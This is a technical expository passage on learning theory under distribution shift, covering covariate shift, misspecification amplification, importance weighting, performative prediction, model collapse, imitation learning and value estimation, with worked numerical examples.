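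*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses an example closer to current systems, idealised networks that infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. In training, the inputs in every prompt have the same covariance, which describes how the input variables vary together. The fully trained network relies on that covariance instead of estimating it from the prompt. With a single input variable whose variance in use is r times its training variance, the paper's formula gives a loss of (1 − r)²ᴸ times the loss from always predicting zero, where L is the number of layers. At r = 1 the loss is zero. At r = 1.5, a four-layer network has 0.4% of the loss from predicting zero. At r = 3, the loss is 4 times that baseline with one layer and 256 times with four. More training prompts of the same kind would not help. When the covariance varies at random between training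 prompts, the network instead learns a general procedure, a form of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

Some developers try to handle missing inputs by making source and target look alike. In domain-adversarial learning, a network learns features that are useful for the task but do not let a second network tell which distribution an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that such matching cannot create labels where the source has none. In the example with alternating points, the two sets of inputs already look almost the same, but this does not help label the even ones.

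A better approach is to let the classifier abstain. In PQ learning, the classifier may decline individual inputs, but at most a small share ε of those from the source. The probability that it answers a target input incorrectly must also be at most ε. In TDS learning, the learner either accepts the whole target set, with a guarantee of low error, or rejects it. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that existing TDS methods may reject a target set that has shifted only slightly.

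Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient TDS method can be turned into an efficient PQ method. PQ learning is known to be computationally hard even for simple classes, such as classifiers with a flat boundary, so TDS learning must be hard for them too unless one makes assumptions about the training distribution. They also showed that this hardness can be avoided for flat boundaries by letting the learner request labels for training inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

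A learner that abstains avoids wrong answers by leaving some inputs unanswered. Neither definition limits how much of a shifted target it may refuse. With the alternating points, a PQ learner would have to refuse nearly all of the target under at least one of the two labellings. However, the developer can use the refusals to identify which inputs need fresh labels.

### The model class is too simple

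A misspecified model cannot match the true relation everywhere, and training puts its errors where they add least to the loss on the old data. For a linear model of sequences, *Learning from Transients* (2026) gives an exact formula for the difference between the best model for the training distribution and the best model for the later one. The difference is a product in which one factor is the part of the relation that the model cannot represent and another is the change in the inputs' covariance. If either factor is zero, the shift adds no lasting error.

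Amortila and colleagues worked out how large the lasting error can be. They assume that some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every input, so that its squared error is at most ε² on any distribution. The learner knows nothing about the target except that no density ratio exceeds C. For least squares they prove that

squared error in use ≤ constant × (C × ε² + C × log(|F| / δ) / n)

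The proof first bounds the error on the source. The best function in the class has a squared error of at most ε² there, and least squares picks one with an error of at most 3ε² plus a term that falls as 1/n. The proof then bounds the error in use, which is the same squared error with each input weighted by its density ratio. No weight exceeds C, so the error in use is at most C times the error on the source.

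The 1/n term vanishes as the sample grows, but C × ε² does not. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, because the shift multiplies the model's unavoidable error by up to C. They also prove a matching lower bound for least squares. Whenever √C × ε is at most 1/2, there is a case where its error is arbitrarily close to C × ε², even with infinite data.

Their construction needs only two functions. Let ε = 0.1 and C = 20. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome at every input is a fair coin toss, and the correct prediction is therefore always 0.5. In use, all inputs lie between 0 and 0.05, which makes them 20 times as common there as in training. The class contains:

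- a steady function, which predicts 0.6 everywhere and has a squared error of 0.01 on both distributions
- a concentrated function, which predicts exactly 0.5 above 0.05 and 0.94 below it

The concentrated function is wrong on only 5% of training inputs. Its squared error there is 0.44² = 0.194, so its average error over the source is 0.0097, slightly below the steady function's 0.01. Least squares with enough data therefore selects the concentrated function, whose error in use is 0.194, even though the class also contains the steady function, whose error in use is 0.01. Raising the concentrated function's value on those inputs from 0.94 towards 0.5 + √20 × 0.1, or about 0.947, brings its error in use arbitrarily close to the floor of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

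More data from the old source make matters worse here. The two functions' training errors are so close that, in a small sample, chance decides between them. As the sample grows, least squares picks the concentrated function more reliably. The normal approximation gives:

| Training records | Chance of selecting the concentrated function | Expected squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53% | 0.11 |
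| 10,000 | 60% | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 78% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.19 |

A held-out test set from the old source would give no warning, since the concentrated function really is the better one there.

The example is deliberately artificial, since any ordinary regression program could also fit a constant of 0.5 and get everything right. The lower bound shows that least squares has no general protection against amplification, but Amortila and colleagues leave open how common amplification is in practice. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern models are large enough to be approximately correct, which would make ε small and help a good deal. With ε = 0.01 and C = 20, the floor is at most of the order of 0.002. But the typical error grows with √C × ε, so if C is 2,500, even a model that could be within one percentage point everywhere may be off by 50 points in use.

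### Importance weighting

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed the oldest remedy, which changes the learning rule by multiplying each training record's loss by its density ratio. The weighted average over the source then equals, in expectation, the ordinary average over the target. In the two-function example, records below 0.05 get a weight of 20 and all others get zero. The weighted error is 0.01 for the steady function and 0.194 for the concentrated one, so the new rule correctly chooses the steady function.

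Importance weighting requires the developer to know the density ratios or estimate them from unlabelled target inputs. Neither is possible if nobody knows yet where the model will be used. The training data must also cover the range of target inputs, because weighting cannot make up for missing records.

The relation between inputs and labels must also be the same in the source and in use, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that it is. Ben-David and colleagues give a pair of examples, adapted here with convenient numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The classifiers are again cut-offs, and all inputs in use lie above 0.9. Without weighting, the best cut-off on the source is 0.7, which gives label 0 to everything in use. With weighting, only the source records above 0.9 count, so the classifier gives label 1 to everything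 in use. Weighting therefore reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero if the relation is unchanged, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if the labels above 0.9 have switched to 0 in use, and the data available to the learner are the same in both cases.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of records. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures this loss for conformal prediction, which puts error ranges around predictions. With m records, the effective number is m / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of the density ratios over the source. No rule that sets a threshold on the same score can do better on every problem. With the inputs of the two-function example, 1 + χ² is 20, so 100,000 records are equivalent to 5,000, which is also the number of inputs expected to fall below 0.05.

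Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the model. Ge and colleagues proved that weighting is less efficient than plain maximum likelihood when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, plain maximum likelihood fails, and the weighted version is the best possible in certain worst cases. Newer corrections try to improve on this trade-off. *TILT* (2026) reports that its method, target-induced loss tilting, helped most clearly when the shift was large, in simulations with models that were deliberately too simple.

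### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues' own remedy needs no information about the target. The concentrated function won because it collected many small gains, of 0.01 each, over the 95% of inputs that hardly matter in use. Disagreement-based regression ignores such small differences. It compares each pair of functions only on the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, usually 3ε, and selects the function whose worst comparison with any rival is best:

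choose f to minimise, over all rivals g, the largest average of W × [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²]

W is 1 where the two predictions differ by at least the threshold and 0 elsewhere. In the example, the threshold is 0.3. For inputs above 0.05, the predictions are 0.6 and 0.5, so W is 0 and the method ignores those inputs. For inputs below 0.05, the predictions are 0.6 and 0.94, so W is 1. The steady function is clearly better on these inputs, so with enough data the method selects it, and the error in use is 0.01.

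In general, Amortila and colleagues prove that

squared error in use ≤ 17 × ε² + constant × C × log(|F| / δ) / n

The part that remains no longer depends on C. Allowing errors of up to 4ε on the ignored inputs contributes at most 16ε², and the best function's own error adds another ε², which gives the factor of 17. With ε = 0.1 and C = 20, the guaranteed floor is 0.17, hardly better than the 0.2 that least squares can have. The gain is much larger when the model is nearly right and the shift is severe. With ε = 0.01 and C = 1,000, least squares can have a floor of 0.1, while the new method guarantees 0.0017. A variant reduces the factor from 17 to 10, but its random error falls only as 1/√n.

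Simpler changes reduce the error less. Averaging the two functions in the example, as the existing star algorithm would do, gives an error of about 0.075, which is better than 0.2 but still grows in proportion to C when C is large.

The main obstacle to using disagreement-based regression is computation. The filter W makes the optimisation problem non-smooth, and Amortila and colleagues know of no efficient way to solve it for realistic model classes. They therefore offer the method as proof that the amplified error comes from least squares rather than from a lack of information in the data. They also apply the method to reinforcement learning, where the inputs depend on the policy.

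The guarantee requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth at every input, but most developers can check only whether a function is close on average over the training data. If the best function in the class is close only on average, its errors may all fall on inputs from the target distribution, and no method that must choose from the class can avoid the amplification.

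## Proofs about retraining on data the model has changed

In the proofs so far, the distribution in use differed from the training distribution but did not depend on the model. Under performativity, it depends on the model because people and institutions act on the predictions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and they congest it. When a hospital model's warnings lead to treatment, the treatment changes the outcomes in the hospital's later records.

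Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its standard mathematical form. They write D(θ) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces:

performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer collects data from the distribution that the current model produces, fits the model with the lowest expected loss on those data and deploys it. The basic version assumes that every round has unlimited records, so there is no random error, and that the environment responds only to the current model.

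A stable point is a model that has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The best achievable model is the one with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. A stable point may not be the best achievable model, because another model might have a lower loss on the different data it would produce.

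Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher prediction makes heads more likely. At the stable point, θ is 0.25, and the model correctly predicts that heads will come up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest expected squared error has a θ of one third. It predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because the more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable.

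Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call this second way of lowering the risk "steering", as opposed to "learning". A gap between a stable model and the best one is therefore not always an error in the ordinary sense. In the coin example, the stable model is the one that gives the true probability.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

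sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the furthest the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. Smoothness is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Curvature (strong convexity) is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum.

The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data distributions differ by at most sensitivity × d, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most smoothness × sensitivity × d. Dividing by the curvature gives the greatest possible distance between the two refitted models. If smoothness × sensitivity / curvature is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance between any two models, and ten rounds cut it to less than a thousandth.

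Retraining can fail if outcomes respond too abruptly to the forecast. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, each wrong by 1, the largest possible error. The best forecast is one half, which is always wrong by one half. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases with a ratio of one or more in which retraining fails, although it may still converge in many other problems with such a ratio.

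### A stable model of watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and visitors watch them for longer as a result. Let f* be a video's quality, meaning the part of its watch time that does not depend on the model, and let f be the current prediction. Average watch time is then αf* + βf, where α is the strength of quality and β is the strength of the model's influence. With squared loss, the best fit for each video is its average watch time, so retraining gives

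f(next) = αf* + βf

Suppose a video's true quality is 1 minute, α = 1, β = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0. The next three predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each round halves the distance to 2, which is twice the true quality. In general, predictions converge to αf* / (1 − β) if β is between −1 and 1. A negative β describes a self-defeating prediction, as in traffic. With β = −0.5, the predictions after the first are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, converging to about 0.67.

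Once the prediction is 2, visitors watch for 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 minutes on average. Monitoring that compares predictions with outcomes shows no fault, and retraining on another million views gives 2 again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Whether the 2 is an error depends on its use. It correctly forecasts next week's viewing, but it is twice the video's quality. If β is the same for every video, all the predictions double and the ranking is still correct. If β varies, the order can reverse. A video of quality 1 with β = 0.5 settles at 2, while a video of quality 1.5 with β = 0, perhaps because people find it by searching for its title, settles at 1.5. The platform then ranks the worse video first, and its viewing data match that ranking.

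The model may also change how often each video appears in the data. This makes no difference here as long as every video keeps appearing, for the same reason that covariate shift alone does no lasting harm to a correct model class. If the platform stops showing a video, it collects no new records of that video, and retraining cannot correct the prediction for it.

Hardt shows that the platform can recover the true quality from three successive models. In the first example, the last two changes in the prediction were 0.5 and 0.25, so β is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting the model's influence from the second of the three predictions gives 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, the video's quality. The calculation also works when β differs between videos. But the predictions must still be changing, since at the stable point both changes are zero, and quality and β must stay constant between rounds.

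### How much worse than the best model

Perdomo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between any stable point and any best model, and the bound shrinks as the sensitivity falls. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound can be too loose to be useful. In one version of their example, the model is a number θ between −10 and 10, the data it produces are z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at 10 and −10. A developer who starts at 10 therefore has one of the two best models, and every round of retraining makes it worse.

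That loss is contrived, but Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, found a gap with ordinary squared loss. Their model is a single forecast θ. The outcome has a mean of μ₀ + μθ and a standard deviation of σ₀ + σθ, so a higher forecast both shifts the outcome and makes it more variable. For σ above zero and μ below one, they proved that

risk of retrained model − lowest risk = lowest risk × σ² / (1 − μ)²

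At σ = μ = 0.5, the fraction equals one, and retraining ends with twice the lowest achievable risk. The formula follows from writing the performative risk as half the sum of two squares:

½ × [(σ₀ + σθ)² + (μ₀ + μθ − θ)²]

The first term is the variance of the outcome, and the second is the squared gap between the outcome's mean and the forecast. In each round, the records come from a model already in use, so the outcome's variance is fixed and refitting can close only the gap.

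If μ₀ = 2 and σ₀ = 1, retraining settles at a forecast of 4. The outcome then averages 4, with a standard deviation of 3, and the risk is 4.5. The forecast with the lowest risk is 1. It is too low, since the outcome then averages 2.5, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5 and the risk to 2.25. As with the coin, retraining leads to a forecast that is right on average but does not minimize risk. Whether the lower risk is desirable depends on whether the forecaster should be making the outcome less variable.

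The gap disappears if the forecast changes only the outcome's mean. With σ = 0, the forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast matches the mean. Kabra and Patel proved this for forecasts of several quantities at once, provided the loss is a squared distance and the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. Under these conditions, retraining finds the best model.

The watch-time example fits this description if the variability of watch time does not depend on the prediction. In that case, predicting 2 for a video of quality 1 minimizes performative risk, and so does the reversed ranking. The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts of what people will do under the model's influence, but those forecasts may not measure what the platform cares about.

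Success also depends on having enough records in each round. Kabra and Patel found that when each round uses N new records and no older ones, the expected squared distance from the stable point approaches (σ₀² / N) / (1 − μ²). For N = 100, σ₀ = 1 and μ = 0.5, this is 0.0133, a third more than the 0.01 from a single sample of 100 records without feedback. The distance stays near this value even as the total number of records grows without limit. This error is random, and slowly increasing N from round to round removes it, as does steadily increasing a penalty on changing the model.

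When retraining does not find the best model, Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data change with the deployed model, then minimising the predicted performative risk. This requires data from several deployed models, or reliable knowledge of how the data change. Confirming that a model is the best is also harder than confirming that it is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that confirming stability only requires checking the model on its own data, whereas confirming the best model requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

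### Regularised retraining

A simpler change is to add a penalty to the loss in each round. Kabra and Patel proved that a penalty of λθ²/2, which pulls the forecast towards zero, can lead retraining to the best forecast. In the example with μ₀ = 2, the right value of λ is 1.5. The update becomes

θ(next) = (2 + 0.5θ) / 2.5

which settles at 1. Calculating λ requires μ₀, μ, σ₀ and σ, and Kabra and Patel acknowledge that the method is impractical without good estimates of such quantities. The penalty also cannot move the forecast past zero. If μ₀ were 0.5, retraining without a penalty would settle at 1 but the best forecast would be −0.5, which no positive λ can reach.

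Hardt uses a penalty for a different purpose, to control strong feedback. If β = 3, the predictions for a video of quality 1 are 0, 1, 4, 13 and so on without limit. Adding δ times the squared prediction to the loss changes the update to

f(next) = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than β in absolute value. With β = 3 and δ = 6, the prediction settles at 0.25 minutes, while actual watch time is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 minutes. The prediction is too low by a factor of seven, but if β is the same for every video, so is this factor, and the ranking by quality is correct.

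Hardt also proved a version without a penalty, in which the platform rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. The predictions form a vector with one coordinate per video, and its direction gives their relative sizes. If φ is the angle between this vector and the vector of true qualities, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β / (α + β). Suppose 90% of the influence on watch time comes from the model and 10% from quality. The factor is then 0.9, and predictions that start at a right angle to the true qualities are within about 11 degrees of them after 22 rounds. The result holds for any strength of positive feedback, but stronger feedback slows convergence.

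This is a strong reply to the claim that feedback must preserve early mistakes, but it requires part of the outcome to be independent of the model and the model to influence every video equally. Hardt proved extensions in which influence varies, but in these either the variation leaves the true direction unchanged or the stable point can differ from that direction, as it did for the reversed pair of videos.

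A large enough penalty can put the reversed pair in the right order. With δ = 1, the first video settles at 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 and the second at 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The penalty works by shrinking the predictions, which reduces their influence. It would not help a platform that always gives the top place to the highest prediction, however small, because there the influence depends on rank.

### Training on model-generated text

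A model that generates text or images can change its later training data more directly, by producing some of it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. They define model collapse as a process in which successive models first lose rare cases and eventually produce a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

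When a model trains on another model's output, errors can come from a finite sample, a model class that cannot represent the distribution, or a learning procedure that does not find the best fit. A finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a kind of sentence makes up one in a thousand of the original texts, and each generation trains on a thousand sentences from the previous model. There is a 37% chance that the first sample contains none. A larger first sample would have reduced this random error, but a model that exactly reproduces its sample will never write the missing kind of sentence, so no later sample of its output can correct the error. With a fixed sample size, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one kind of sentence.

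Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for normal distributions. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of the previous generation's outputs, the variance tends to zero and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Later generations predicted real text less well, though they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the experimenters included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

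Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the internet do not usually replace old data. They analysed a linear regression in which each model supplies noisy labels for the next. If each model trains only on the latest labels, the nth model's squared error is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, starting with the original real data, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive, so they add 1/i² of the first model's squared error.

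| Model in the sequence | Error if new data replace old | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Keeping the real data therefore prevents runaway error in this setting, but the hundredth model is worse than the first despite being trained on a hundred times as much data. The generated labels contain no new information about the true relation.

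Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw much the same in experiments. In small language models trained on children's stories, loss on held-out stories rose when new data replaced old but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested whether later models stayed close to those stories, not to human writing. In a model of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse severely despite it.

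Some of the disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded, which is a weaker requirement than the error going to zero.

The error goes to zero only if new real data keep arriving. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied estimates of a normal distribution's mean and variance from a growing pool of real and generated records, with no labels to tell them apart. For each round, they divide the expected number of new real records by the size of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed share of real data in the new batches, even 1%, is enough.

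Convergence can be extremely slow, though. Hardt analysed a similar pool for language models with unlimited data in each round and found that the initial error falls as the number of rounds to the power −s, where s is the real share of each new batch. A tenfold reduction therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds if half of the new data are real, and about ten billion times as many if a tenth are. In the latter case, the error still approaches zero in theory, but too slowly to disappear in practice. Turgeman and Tirer found that estimates of the mean converge at the best possible rate when less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly when more than half is.

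These results seem to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which reports that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two settings differ in the source of the synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, successive generators improve by learning from real data, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* the source of the synthetic labels stays wrong in the same way however much data it supplies.

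*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) gives the size of the resulting error floor. If a fixed share p of the labels comes from a biased source, the fitted relation ends up a fraction p of the way from the true relation to the biased one, so the remaining squared error is p² times the source's squared error. This is a quarter of the source's error at 50% and a ten-thousandth at 1%, where the floor matters only once all other errors are very small. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models can make the damage worse, although extremely large ones may reduce it.

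Evidence from large language models is less alarming than the strongest theorems. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training on synthetic text. Mixing rephrased versions of existing documents with natural text did not degrade performance at the scales tested. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often did, especially when the total dataset was small. These results do not show what would happen over many rounds.

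The order of training also matters. Li and Zou proved that training on the biased labels first and the real ones afterwards removes the floor, because enough real data erase the effect of the first stage. Developers can do this with synthetic data they have made themselves. They would first have to identify which parts a model wrote if they used text from the web, and Turgeman and Tirer consider it unrealistic to separate those parts exactly.

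## Proofs about reinforcement learning: the policy changes its own data

A watch-time model changes its later data through visitors' responses, but a reinforcement learning policy does so more directly, because its actions determine which states come next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a whole history of states, actions and rewards as a product. Some factors are the environment's probabilities for each reward and next state, given a state and action. The others are the policy's probabilities of choosing each action in each state. Training changes only the policy's factors, but this changes how often every later state occurs.

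Improving a policy produces a covariate shift, because the states occur in different proportions while the same action in the same state still has the same consequences. Suppose a warehouse robot turns right at a junction on 1% of its trips, and training raises this to 90%. The states beyond the right turn become 90 times as common as in the records. If a second such junction follows, the states beyond both right turns become 90 × 90 = 8,100 times as common. The density ratio determines how many records a predictor needs, and for a policy these ratios can multiply from step to step.

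### Copying an expert

The simplest proofs concern imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert and never sees a reward. Behaviour cloning treats this as ordinary prediction, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the outcome. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and Bagnell on what this can cost. If the clone disagrees with the expert in a share e of the states the expert visits, a run lasts T steps and each step costs at most 1, then

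extra cost of the clone ≤ T² × e

One factor of T arises because the clone has T chances to depart from the expert. Until its first disagreement, it passes through the same states as the expert, so the chance that it departs during the run is at most T × e. The other factor arises because, after a departure, the clone may be in states that no demonstration covers and may do everything wrong until the end, at a cost of at most T. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone departs from the expert in at most 10% of runs, and the extra cost in each of those is at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10.

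Growth of this kind can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and each output depends on the one before. Given the correct previous output, the model errs 0.1% of the time, or an expected 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. When it relies on its own previous outputs, the expected number of mistakes over those 100 steps is 4.7.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), changes where the training data comes from. In the first round, the learner trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner's current policy acts, the expert labels every state the policy reaches with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

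For a policy that errs in a share e of the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ u × T × e

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts from a run by the expert and hands over one more step at a time to the learner, with the expert always finishing the run. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step. With u = 1 and the same e and T as before, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

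This comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because e is measured on different states in the two bounds. The learner's own states may be harder than the expert's, so its error may be larger there. DAgger's bound also depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert can return to its usual path within a few steps, u is small, but if one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

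More demonstrations can reduce an error even when it compounds. If they reduce e from 0.001 to 0.00001, the cloning bound falls from 10 to 0.1. The demonstrations don't need to cover any states off the expert's path, because a more accurate clone leaves that path less often. But if e falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

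### When demonstrations alone are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can often avoid even this penalty. The older argument bounds the error at a typical step, then multiplies by T to get the chance of a departure somewhere in the run. The paper bounds that chance directly. Its version of cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The sum of this loss over a run measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training becomes maximum likelihood estimation of entire runs.

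Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the class Π of candidate policies contains the expert. With n demonstrations and a total reward of at most R per run, the clone then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8 × R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the task's length.

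This requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as the policies in nearly all practical work do. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and labels from an interactive expert can reduce it. Foster and colleagues proved that without such structure, no interactive method can in general improve on a loss of order T/n, even in a problem with two states, two actions and an expert who can recover from any mistake. Experts who choose at random are harder to copy, and if every step carries a reward, the learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to T², with or without interaction.

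Interaction can still help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a pattern too complicated to learn from few demonstrations, but the second action can make up for a mistake in the first. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, whereas a clone is trained only on the expert's own runs, so it has to learn the complicated pattern.

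Robots raise a further difficulty because a robot arm's movements never match the expert's exactly. In an unstable system, a deviation that grows by 10% a step is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Simchowitz and co-authors proved that changing the learning procedure cannot in general prevent this exponential growth. The paper therefore studies exploratory data collection and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time.

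### An imitator that cannot represent the expert

Compounding does become permanent when no policy in the class can copy the expert. A driving policy that receives only the current camera frame cannot imitate a driver who remembers that a child has just run behind a parked car. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert in a share e₀ of states, Foster and colleagues give the guarantee for cloning with a simple count of disagreements as

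lost reward ≤ constant × R × T × (log(|Π| / δ) / n + e₀)

and this is tight in general. More demonstrations shrink only the first term in the brackets. With R = T = 100 and e₀ = 0.001, the second term contributes about 10, leaving the constant aside, however many demonstrations the learner has. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound for experts who act on information missing from the records, and it also grows as T².

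The logarithmic loss does not solve this problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this loss for imitation in general, including language models trained to predict the next piece of text. The paper measures the gap between the learner's sequences and the expert's by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In some problems the best model in the class is at a distance of ε², but training on unlimited data selects one at a distance of order T × ε². With ε² = 0.001 and T = 100, the selected model's distance is of order 0.1.

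As with disagreement-based regression, the data contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that another estimator comes within a constant factor of the best model for any T, but it requires an impractical optimisation. Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive imitation, will in some cases multiply the unavoidable error by a factor proportional to T. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant for one simple class of models. If the sequences use only two symbols, extra computation can divide the factor by a chosen constant.

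In experiments where the expert has more information than the learner, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also points to misspecification, more than sampling error, as the reason cloning gets worse over long tasks. The remaining error would then depend on which model and inputs the developer chooses.

The length of the demonstrations can also matter. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses language-model agents that work at a computer's command line. In its bound, training on only part of a long task adds a bias, which disappears when the agent learns from all T steps. The estimation error grows with length, so longer demonstrations lower the bound only while the bias falls faster than the estimation error rises. The true error need not follow the bound.

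### The value of an untried action

An imitator needs an expert worth copying. To do better than its records, a learner has to estimate what different actions are worth, and many methods do this with the Bellman update. If an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state, its value becomes

new value = r + γ × (highest current value of any action in the new state)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

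Suppose a robot's records contain many trips from a loading bay to a junction, where the robot always took action A and earned a reward of 1. It never took action B, which would have earned 0. The model must still assign B a value, and its estimate is 1.5. With γ = 1 and no reward for the drive itself, the update for driving to the junction gives 0 + max(1, 1.5) = 1.5, although the drive's true value is 1.

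Now suppose the robot could do a different job at the loading bay that earns 1.2, and that the records contain many examples of it. With correct values the robot would stay and earn 1.2, but the inflated value makes it drive to the junction, pick B and earn nothing. The wrong guess about B has caused a mistake in an earlier choice, even though the robot had tried both options there many times.

Another million records of A would confirm that A is worth 1 but provide no information about B. Trying B once corrects the error, because the robot earns 0 and the next updates lower the value of B to 0 and the value of the drive to 1. From then on, the robot stays at the loading bay.

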